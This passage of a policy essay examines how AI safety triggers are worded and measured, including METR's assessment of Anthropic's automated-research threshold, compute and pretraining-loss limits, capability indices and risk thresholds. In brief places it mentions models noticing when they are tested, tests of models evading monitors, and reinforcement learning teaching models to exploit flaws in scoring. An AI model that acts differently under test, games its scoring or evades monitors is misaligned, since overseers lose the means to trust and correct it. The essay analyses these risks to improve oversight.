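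*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes were more important in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further over the next year. But much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so it is less informative about the messier parts of research.

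Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate safety concern, because publishing ways to make faster progress would worsen the risk that the threshold is about. The redactions also protect the company's commercial secrets. METR kept the right to state that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

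The redacted material might not have settled the matter, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Internal data still matters, because the scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz points out that one could argue this from public models alone.

### Has the threshold been crossed?

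Cotra thinks Anthropic has met the threshold, based on METR's public findings and the wording of version 3.4. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. In the same week, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's central estimates don't quite support Cotra's conclusion. The wording requires a doubling compared with progress without AI as well as with the past. Set the earlier rate at 1, so that the current rate is 1.9 and the acceleration is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that, it contributes 0.72, and without it the rate would be 1.18. Progress is then

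1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI.

For this figure to reach 2 with the same 80% share, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before, which is near the top of METR's interval. But AI was already helping somewhat during METR's baseline period. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that it made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Correcting for that would lower the estimated rate of progress without AI and raise the figure. The calculation can't settle whether the threshold had been crossed by October 2026, but it shows that "twice as fast as a year ago" is not the same as meeting the policy's definition.

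The word "expect" makes it much easier to argue that the threshold has been met. Progress was close to double its old rate, AI was probably the main cause, and METR saw nothing that would stop progress from speeding up. A few days after Cotra's post, Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of the models it expected to build. This fits the evidence better than waiting for a measured doubling or insisting that one had already occurred.

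It also weakens the most cynical explanation of the July rewrite, that Anthropic narrowed the wording to avoid its own trigger, because doing so would have gained the company at most four months. Anthropic's incentives may also have changed. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press that METR's assessment took place while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may welcome faster progress, and a company that conceals a known risk from them can face legal trouble, so Anthropic may have been under less pressure than before to deny the acceleration.

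The remaining objection is that the new trigger would probably be met later than the old one. The 2024 trigger could have been met when a model replaced one junior employee, probably well before the pace of progress doubled. The 2026 trigger is met at around that doubling, when a year's progress takes six months. If Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports six months apart, the longest gap its policy allows, as much could then change between two reports as used to change in a year.

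## Would a single measure of general ability make a better trigger?

Anthropic's trouble with its automated-research threshold came partly from tests that had become too easy. A single measure of general ability might avoid this. Companies wouldn't need a separate test for each danger. A narrow system should score low, and a general system should score high even if nobody had thought to test for a particular harm it could do. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, how well a model predicts text, and an index that combines many benchmarks.

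### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and some laws use it as a trigger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later that year California used the same 10²⁶ threshold in its legal definition of a frontier model.

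*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why compute appealed to regulators. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so governments can find out who is planning one. The size of a run also roughly predicts how capable the model will be, which gives governments time to prepare. A developer can calculate how much compute a run will use before training starts, and weak elicitation can't lower that figure.

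But compute measures what goes into a model, and developers keep getting more out of the same amount. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. Even at the slowest of these rates it halves three times in two years, so a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would need only

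10²⁶ / 2³ ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁵

in 2026. To keep the limit at the same level of ability, lawmakers would have to lower it by almost two-thirds every year.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training, and that many of the models used considerably less. A commenter replied that the largest models, such as Mythos, may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. Still, a model below the limit falls outside California's definition, however capable it is.

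backslashN also sees a problem for international agreements. Some proposals assume that inspectors could find dangerous training runs by watching the largest computing clusters. If companies can train frontier models with less compute than outsiders thought, smaller clusters that nobody watches may soon be enough, or may be already.

Compute can rank two models from the same company in the wrong order. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch's capability index and GPT-4.5 about 138, so a compute limit set between them would have caught only the weaker model. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text. Epoch thinks OpenAI used less compute because it was in a hurry and scaling up post-training takes longer on a large new model.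 Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, so the reversal may have been temporary.

If compute were the only condition, a narrow system could cross the limit, because a company could use 10²⁶ operations to train a program that plays Go. The European and Californian rules prevent this by covering only general-purpose models, but that also excludes dangerous narrow systems. Biden's order dealt with those through a second limit of 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Its drafters evidently didn't think one number could cover both general and narrow systems.

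Compute works better for deciding which models need a closer look. The AI Act uses it somewhat like this, since a company can argue that its model is harmless despite being above the limit, and the European Commission can add models below it.

### Pretraining loss and the common-limits proposal

A language model starts by learning to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. Its developers then give it text it hasn't seen and check how much probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

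L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual token)

Here *N* is the number of tokens. Suppose that a model gave the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6. Its loss is

(0.11 + 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.51) / 4 = 0.73.

The unexpected third token contributes more than half of the total. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Researchers also use *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is the same as log-perplexity. The perplexity here is about 2.1, which means the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

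In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use loss as a shared measure. He describes pretraining as building a compressor, because text that a model can predict well can be stored in less space. He thinks the many other techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from this simple process, and that surprising new abilities mainly appear when compression improves.

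Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to support the idea. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and warns that companies may not be testing for them. He also expects that by then, today's methods of checking a model's alignment will work less well and models will notice more often that they are being tested.

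He therefore proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. After meeting the milestone, developers would agree on the next limit.

This conditional commitment is unusual because its trigger doesn't name a harm. Karnofsky wanted each tripwire to be part of a plausible account of how a catastrophe would happen. Pachocki's limit could cover dangers that nobody has described yet, but nobody can say what a model with a loss of 0.70 will be able to do. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, said that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The range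 from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from recent progress, so a limit there could come too early or too late.

If the extrapolation is roughly right, companies have little time to agree on a limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's data for METR. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. At the old rate, getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take

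0.06 / 0.022 ≈ 2.7 years.

At the new rate it would take 0.06 / 0.156 ≈ 0.38 years, or less than five months.

The faster rate is less certain than the slower one. OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, and the change came in February 2026, so the faster rate rests on less than a year of releases. The test data are a small sample of OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, since recent models train more on code than older ones did. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens.

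In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that the losses of models with public weights on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection correlated strongly, which gives some reassurance about using code for the measurement. He couldn't check this for OpenAI's models.

### Similar loss, different ability

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and called loss an "excellent research tool". But he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his best evidence, which compares OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capability index. The last column adds Epoch AI's own published scores.

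| Model | Pretraining loss | Index, Anthropic's version | Index, Epoch's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher in Anthropic's version. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either, but its score falls between theirs. An agreed loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Measurement error is unlikely to explain o3's higher score than GPT-4.5, because Epoch's 90% range for GPT-4.5 ends at 139.4 and its range for o3 begins at 145.3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

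Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for good results. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from this stage or from reasoning in writing before it answers. Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning doesn't lower the loss.

Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to indicate a minimum for its ability but no maximum. Crossing the limit would therefore be evidence that a model is capable, but a model that stayed within the limit could still be dangerous. Karnofsky's biology quiz has the opposite weakness, since only a failure gave a clear result. For a trigger meant to prevent catastrophes, loss has the worse weakness because it makes missed dangers more likely.

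Ivanov estimated how much progress such a limit would miss. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 that predicts a model's index score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so scores would have risen at about 52% of that pace without any improvement in loss.

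If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. A model could still gain nearly 14 points in two years, about the distance from GPT-4o to o1. Ivanov isn't sure that his result carries over, especially if a limit left companies with post-training as their only way to improve. They would then probably put more effort into it, and progress at a fixed loss could speed up.

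Kaplan also worries that a limit could lead companies to build smaller pretrained models and train them harder afterwards, which may be less safe. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it can teach a model to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds a concern from Anthropic's reply, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

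*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, develops that last concern. Better methods would accumulate unused while the limit held. A rival could steal them, or a company that left the agreement could apply them all at once and quickly make the progress that the limit had delayed. The group also finds it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. A general system could then become dangerous in the way Anthropic's automated-research threshold describes without ever reaching the limit on loss.

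### Comparing and manipulating loss

Companies can't yet compare their losses directly. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so the average loss is lower. Imagine that two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 60. If one company splits the passage into 75 tokens and the other into 100, their averages are

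60 / 75 = 0.80 and 60 / 100 = 0.60.

Only the second model would have crossed a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove the difference. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied to Manheim that this kind of adjustment isn't hard, and Ivanov made one in his analysis. Companies would also need to use the same test data, which Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could put together fairly easily. Until then, outsiders can compare the shapes of the two published curves but not their heights.

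Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. Larsen and colleagues imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give every token containing that letter a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its loss would be infinite. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but there may be subtler ones. Suppose that a company made the correct token about 22,000 times less likely at one position in every hundred. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so the average loss would rise by

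0.01 × 10 = 0.10.

That is more than the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and if the company chose unimportant tokens, users might hardly notice.

To catch this, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to reveal hidden abilities. They might still struggle to classify an honest change of method. For example, a company could start training its models to predict several tokens at once, and such a model might be worse at predicting one token at a time without being any less capable.

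In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says loss is very easy to manipulate. Manheim replies that it is harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, unless a company sabotages it on purpose. Past experience doesn't settle the question, because companies have always wanted their loss to be low. A limit on loss would give them a reason to want it higher, much as a test for weapons capabilities gives them a reason to want their model to fail.

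A model trained almost entirely on code might cross a limit on loss if the test data were also code, even if it could do little else. A broad mixture of test texts would make that much harder. Systems that don't predict ordinary text, such as Deep Blue or a program that designs proteins, would have no comparable score, however dangerous they were. A limit on loss therefore works fairly well at excluding harmless narrow systems, but only because it excludes narrow systems whether or not they are dangerous.

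### The case for loss anyway

Pachocki anticipated several of these objections. In his post, he names four problems: companies are hard to compare, loss isn't connected to tests that people can act on, progress also happens outside pretraining, and the floor for loss is unknown. There is a floor because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how far loss can fall before only that part is left. He also refers to "other measurements" in his proposal, so he wasn't suggesting that companies rely on loss alone.

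Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticism but still support a limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI development. They argue that an incomplete rule is better than none, that people would probably notice blatant manipulation, and that companies could improve the standard over time. They would like the limit much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods, and they want an independent body to judge compliance.

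This argument depends on what the limit is for. Larsen and colleagues think AI development should slow down now because safety methods, security and society are all unprepared, so it doesn't matter much to them that nobody knows which abilities a given loss brings. That is a problem for anyone who wants a trigger that fires when a particular danger arrives. Manheim goes further and would stop all training until there are agreed rules.

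Both sides could accept a more modest use of loss. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins and use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If loss falls sharply, a safety team could start preparing harder tests while the model is still unfinished. Loss also reflects improvements in pretraining methods, which a compute limit misses. Unlike a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, it still distinguishes the newest models from one another.

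### How a capability index works

Kaplan would replace a limit on loss with a capability index, used alongside tests of whether models can evade monitors and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. An index measures finished models, so it includes the gains from reinforcement learning that loss leaves out.

Epoch's index uses *item response theory*, a method that psychologists developed for comparing people who have taken different exams. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a curve:

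score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. If *a* is 1, a model scores 73% when its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. A computer looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores at once. METR's time horizon uses the same kind of curve, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of task length as the difficulty.

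Not every model has to take every test. Suppose an old model and a middling one have both taken an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new model have both taken a hard one. The middling model connects the two benchmarks, so the method can compare the old model with the new one even though they share no test. This also lets the index continue after models saturate a benchmark, as long as enough models have taken both the old tests and the new ones.

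A narrow system can score high on the index if it takes only the tests that suit it. Imagine five benchmarks of equal difficulty, all with *a* = 1. A mathematics program scores 98% on one of them and 5% on each of the others, while a general model scores 50% on all five. If the index uses only the mathematics benchmark, the program's ability is

ln(0.98 / 0.02) ≈ 3.9 units above the difficulty.

With all five, its average score is 23.6%, and its ability becomes

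ln(0.236 / 0.764) ≈ −1.2,

which is well below the general model's zero. A trigger based on an index should therefore say which benchmarks every model has to take.

The same averaging can hide a danger. If the mathematics program were a hacking program instead, the complete index would rank a serious threat below a harmless general model. A general model can also stay below the threshold because it is poor at something an attacker doesn't need, such as reading images. An index measures breadth better than any single benchmark does, but a system may not need breadth to cause harm.

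It isn't very precise at the top of the scale either. Epoch gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% range from 159.3 to 165.8, and Claude Opus 5 a score of 161.6, with a range from 158.9 to 164.7. A trigger at 162 would fire for Fable 5 but not for Opus 5, even though their ranges mostly overlap. The leading models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so the range for Fable 5 covers more than five months of progress.

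### A scale without equal units

Unlike degrees on a thermometer, the points on a capability index are not guaranteed to be equal in size. The order of the models comes mostly from their benchmark scores, but the distances between them depend on the shape of the curve the method assumes. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and stretch some parts of the scale more than others. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the data would determine little more than the order.

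Equal steps on other measures don't correspond to equal gains in ability. METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, that one update would have been a larger advance than all previous progress in AI. On Epoch's index, the two models differ by five points, or about four months of ordinary progress. Loss has the same problem, since a fall of 0.1 may bring a few new abilities at one point on the scale and many at another.

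The benchmarks also change along with the models. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. It also reports that three of the four measures it examined show an acceleration, including the index and the time horizon. But many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared at about the same time as the reasoning models, and they seem to separate models more sharply than older ones did, which could make steady progress look like a speed-up. METR's test could exaggerate progress in a similar way where its very short tasks give way to longer ones. If so, the agreement between the index and the time horizon is weaker evidence of acceleration than it appears. Even so, the rise in practical uses since 2024 suggests that much of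 the acceleration was real.

A trigger set at a fixed score, such as 165, requires only that models above that score are usually more capable than models below it. The step from 160 to 165 need not be as large as the step from 150 to 155. Unequal steps are a bigger problem for a safety margin, because a five-point buffer may represent a small advance on one part of the scale and a large one on another. They also affect any trigger based on the speed of progress, including Anthropic's automated-research threshold. METR's main estimate for that threshold relied on Anthropic's version of the index.

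A trigger set at a fixed score also needs to specify a version of the index, because Epoch can change every model's score by adding benchmarks or refitting the curves. o3's scores in the two current versions differ by two points, which is nearly two months of progress at the recent rate.

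## How can a trigger be worded to resist both errors?

Anyone who writes a trigger has to decide how much to specify in advance. A named test with a pass mark leaves little to argue about later, but it may measure the wrong thing. If the decision is left to people's judgement, they can consider all the evidence, though they usually work for the company that would have to act.

### Fixed tests or judgement

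When Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with an affirmative case in October 2024, it gave up other exact rules too. Under the first policy, for example, testers could satisfy the rule on elicitation by using 1% of a model's computing power on it. The new policy required them to match the effort they expected from a real attacker. The new standard describes the aim better, since an attacker won't stop at 1%, but outsiders can't easily check whether a company has met it.

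SaferAI, a French organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, criticised the revision for losing precision. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collects similar complaints about several companies' policies, including that a threshold as loose as "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon may never trigger anything. Pistillo also cites a British government recommendation that observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. This is a good standard for any trigger, and the disagreement between METR and Anthropic over the company's July models shows that Anthropic's automated-research threshold does not meet it.

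The loss of precision was smaller than it sounds, because the first policy had not specified any test in full detail. Fixed tests also become too easy as models improve. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes tasks that METR spent months designing to take a human researcher eight hours. AI models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Painter, METR's policy director, points out that an affirmative case also needs hard tests, at least when it argues that a model lacks an ability. Testers have to keep raising the difficulty until the model fails, and if it never fails, they can't make that argument.

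A company can combine the two approaches by keeping the harm, the baseline, the decision-maker and the default for unclear evidence fixed while it continues to improve the tests. The default matters most. Under the 2024 rule, the safeguards applied when a result was unclear. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The company could regain some precision with little effort by publishing its planned tests before a model finishes training and allowing itself to add tests later but not drop any.

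### What happened to OpenAI's AGI clause

Companies have also put capability triggers into commercial contracts. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it gained rights to OpenAI's technology that would end once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

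Willison (2026) remarks in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract needs something more concrete. OpenAI and Microsoft apparently saw the same need. In 2023 they reportedly added a requirement that the AI systems also generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors, according to The Decoder, which relays a report by The Information. When this was reported, OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

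Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it can be wrong in both directions as a sign of general ability. A program that only traded shares might earn $100 billion, and a general system that OpenAI kept for its own research might earn nothing. Requiring both general ability and profit prevents the first error but makes the second more likely. That may suit investors, who mostly care about getting their money back, but it would be a serious mistake in a safety trigger because an unprofitable system can be just as dangerous.

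Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The companies then agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration. They also made fewer of Microsoft's rights depend on such a declaration. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, with or without AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

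Six months later they largely abandoned the trigger. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take this to mean that the AGI clause is dead.

OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, so each had a strong reason to check the other. Even so, they eventually preferred dates and a cap to a definition of AGI. A safety commitment is in a weaker position because the public, which bears the risk, isn't a party to it and can't refuse an amendment.

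However, the phrase "whichever is first" is worth copying. A company could promise a safeguard once a model reaches the threshold or on a set date, unless an outside reviewer agrees that its models are still below the threshold. The safeguard would then take effect even if the capability trigger failed. But progress doesn't follow a schedule, so the date may come long before the safeguard is needed.

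### How the scoring rule decides the result

A trigger that uses several tests needs a rule for combining their results, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the tests. Suppose the feared harm is a sharp acceleration of AI research, and a company scores its models from 0 to 100 on coding, running experiments, finding faults, analysing results and choosing what to study. The table shows the scores, in that order, for three invented systems: two general ones, which we assume are dangerous, and a narrow one, which we assume is harmless.

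| Rule | Narrow system (98, 20, 15, 25, 10) | Uneven general system (92, 90, 88, 91, 40) | Even general system (72, 74, 71, 73, 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any score above 90 | False alarm | Justified firing | Missed danger |
| Mean above 70 | Correct silence (mean 33.6) | Justified firing (mean 80.2) | Justified firing (mean 73) |
| All scores above 70 | Correct silence | Missed danger | Justified firing |
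| Four of five above 70 | Correct silence | Justified firing | Justified firing |

A trigger that requires only one high score has the same flaw as the chess milestone, since a system with one brilliant skill sets it off. If every score must be high, a dangerous system with a single weakness won't set off the trigger. A company could also avoid the trigger by eliciting just one skill badly.

The other two rules classify all three systems correctly, but they can give different results for a fourth. Scores of 100, 100, 100, 30 and 25 have a mean of 71, so the mean rule sets off the trigger for a system that lacks two of the skills. Scores of 95, 95, 95, 69 and 69 have a mean of almost 85 but fail the four-of-five rule because two of them are one point too low. A company that worries most about missed dangers could let either rule set off the trigger.

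Both rules work only if the tests cover distinct skills. If four of the five tests were different kinds of coding problem, the narrow system might score 98 on each of those and 10 on the fifth. Its mean would be 80.4, and it would satisfy both rules.

Weak elicitation can also undo the good results. If clumsy prompting lowered each system's score by five points on every test, the even general system would score 67, 69, 66, 68 and 70, for a mean of 68, and none of the four rules would fire. The uneven system would still comfortably satisfy the mean and four-of-five rules.

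It also matters which skill is missing. The uneven system is weak at choosing what to study, but the company's own researchers can do that for it, so the acceleration could still happen. If the feared harm were an AI system that did research with no people involved, the same weakness might make the system safe, and requiring every score to exceed 70 would be the right rule. A trigger should name the skills that users can supply and exclude them from the requirement.

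For some harms, the drafter should not require breadth. If the example tested finding and exploiting software flaws instead of coding, and the feared harm were a wave of cyberattacks, the narrow system might be the most dangerous of the three, but the mean, all-five and four-of-five rules would all miss it. A better trigger would require only a score above 90 on that one skill.

### Starting from the harm

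Reviewers can't settle whether breadth matters until the trigger specifies the harm as well as the test. Specifying the harm also helps them deal with a result that looks odd, such as a top score from a program that can't do anything else. But a company can use the same wording to explain away an unwelcome score, unless the trigger requires it to name a replacement test immediately.

A drafter can go further and state how much risk of that harm is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold. For example, an AI system might be allowed to add no more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Other industries already set such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a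 billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

The best argument for a risk threshold is that a company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to persuade itself that its latest model's risk is tolerable. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a fixed limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Somebody also has to weigh possible deaths against the technology's benefits, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to do that.

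They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. The company picks an acceptable level of risk, traces how a model could cause the harm, estimates the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit, and uses that level as the trigger. Day-to-day decisions then depend on something testers can measure, and the company has a reason for where it set the threshold, which most company frameworks lack.

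In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method across companies. They propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way to measure it, but would let each company set a stricter one. Existing thresholds are hard to compare because they measure different things. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much extra harm a model is likely to cause, while OpenAI's High threshold depends on what the model can do, so a model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

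For misuse, their common unit is expected harm, which they calculate separately for each kind of attack:

expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

They calculate the expected harm with and without AI and take the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a publicly available model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so AI adds $200 million.

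The method also adjusts for how the company releases the model. For example, limiting access to trusted users might cut the added harm from $200 million to $40 million, while publishing the weights might triple it to $600 million. With a limit of $100 million, the company could then offer the model to trusted users without further safeguards, but not to the general public. The calculation doesn't include breadth, so it treats a narrow hacking program and a general model the same if they do the same damage.

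The weakness of this approach is that its inputs are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues describe their values for attack volumes, success rates and the effect of release as illustrative. Even the cost of cybercrime without AI is very uncertain. They estimate it at about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Small errors also compound when an attack has several stages. An attack with five stages has a 33% chance of success if each stage has an 80% chance, but only a 17% chance if each has a 70% chance.

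For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence is too limited to support any number. For automated AI research, they do not estimate harm. Their procedure is to measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it. They say this covers the wording of all three leading companies, but Anthropic's revisions suggest that most disagreements will be about the choice of baseline. The method is already useful for exposing the assumptions behind a threshold, but it would be premature to rely on it alone to decide whether a trigger has fired.

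### One system and fresh tasks

A trigger about general ability should require one unchanged system to take every test, with the same tools and budget. Otherwise a company could pass by combining results from several specialist systems or by tuning a separate version for each test. The unity requirement in the Metaculus question on weakly general AI is meant to prevent companies from combining specialists.

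For misuse, judging each system on its own can hide a real danger. An attacker can combine a language model with a biological design program, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it further. A misuse trigger should therefore apply to the strongest combination that an attacker could plausibly put together, even if no single part would set it off.

New, unpublished tasks make it harder for a model to pass by recalling answers. They are expensive to prepare, though, and outsiders can't judge their quality without seeing them. A tester can release each set after using it, but then has to pay for a new one. Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from training on a close substitute, as happened with the Winograd challenge.

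### Early warnings, use and effects

Pistillo proposes that companies replace their capability thresholds with "precursory capabilities", the components from which a dangerous ability could develop. A standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization would agree on a common list, perhaps after the Frontier Model Forum had drafted it. Companies would then test for the same capabilities and get earlier warning.

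Early warnings are a good addition to the main thresholds but shouldn't replace them. A model can have many components of an ability without the whole ability, as the laboratory trial with novices suggested. Agreeing on a standard list would also take time, and companies might stop looking for dangers that aren't on it.

Painter suggests that as tests become too easy, the "if" part of a commitment may have to depend on how people use a model or on reports of incidents. For automated research, a company could measure the share of research tasks it hands to AI, or count the changes to its training code that no person reviews. It already has these records, and a model can't raise the numbers by memorising answers. The measure should cover all of the company's models together, because otherwise the company could stay below the limit by dividing the work among them.

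Triggers based on use work best inside the company, which can see how its own staff and systems use its models but can't expect criminals to report their use. A trigger based on harm also comes too late for the worst risks. Nearly everyone would accept a promise to act once somebody had built a biological weapon that they couldn't have built without AI, but the first proof might be an epidemic. A controlled experiment with a safe substitute task gives evidence earlier, but someone has to pay for it before anybody knows whether the danger is real.

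### Several triggers for one harm

Since every kind of trigger has its own weakness, a company can use several and act when any one of them fires. Imagine three triggers, based on a test, a measure of use and an expert review. Each catches 80% of dangerous systems and fires for 10% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a dangerous system is

0.2³ = 0.8%,

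compared with 20% for one trigger. But the chance that at least one of them fires for a harmless system rises from 10% to

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

With 100 dangerous systems and 900 harmless ones, as in the earlier examples, about 99 of the dangerous systems and 244 of the harmless ones set off an alarm. Only 29% of alarms are then justified, compared with 47% with a single trigger. That many false alarms is reasonable if an alarm leads to better security or extra tests, but hard to justify if it leads to a pause.

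The errors are unlikely to be independent. If the experts base their review mostly on the test results, the review and the tests will both miss a system that does badly in tests. The three should use different evidence, and preferably different people.

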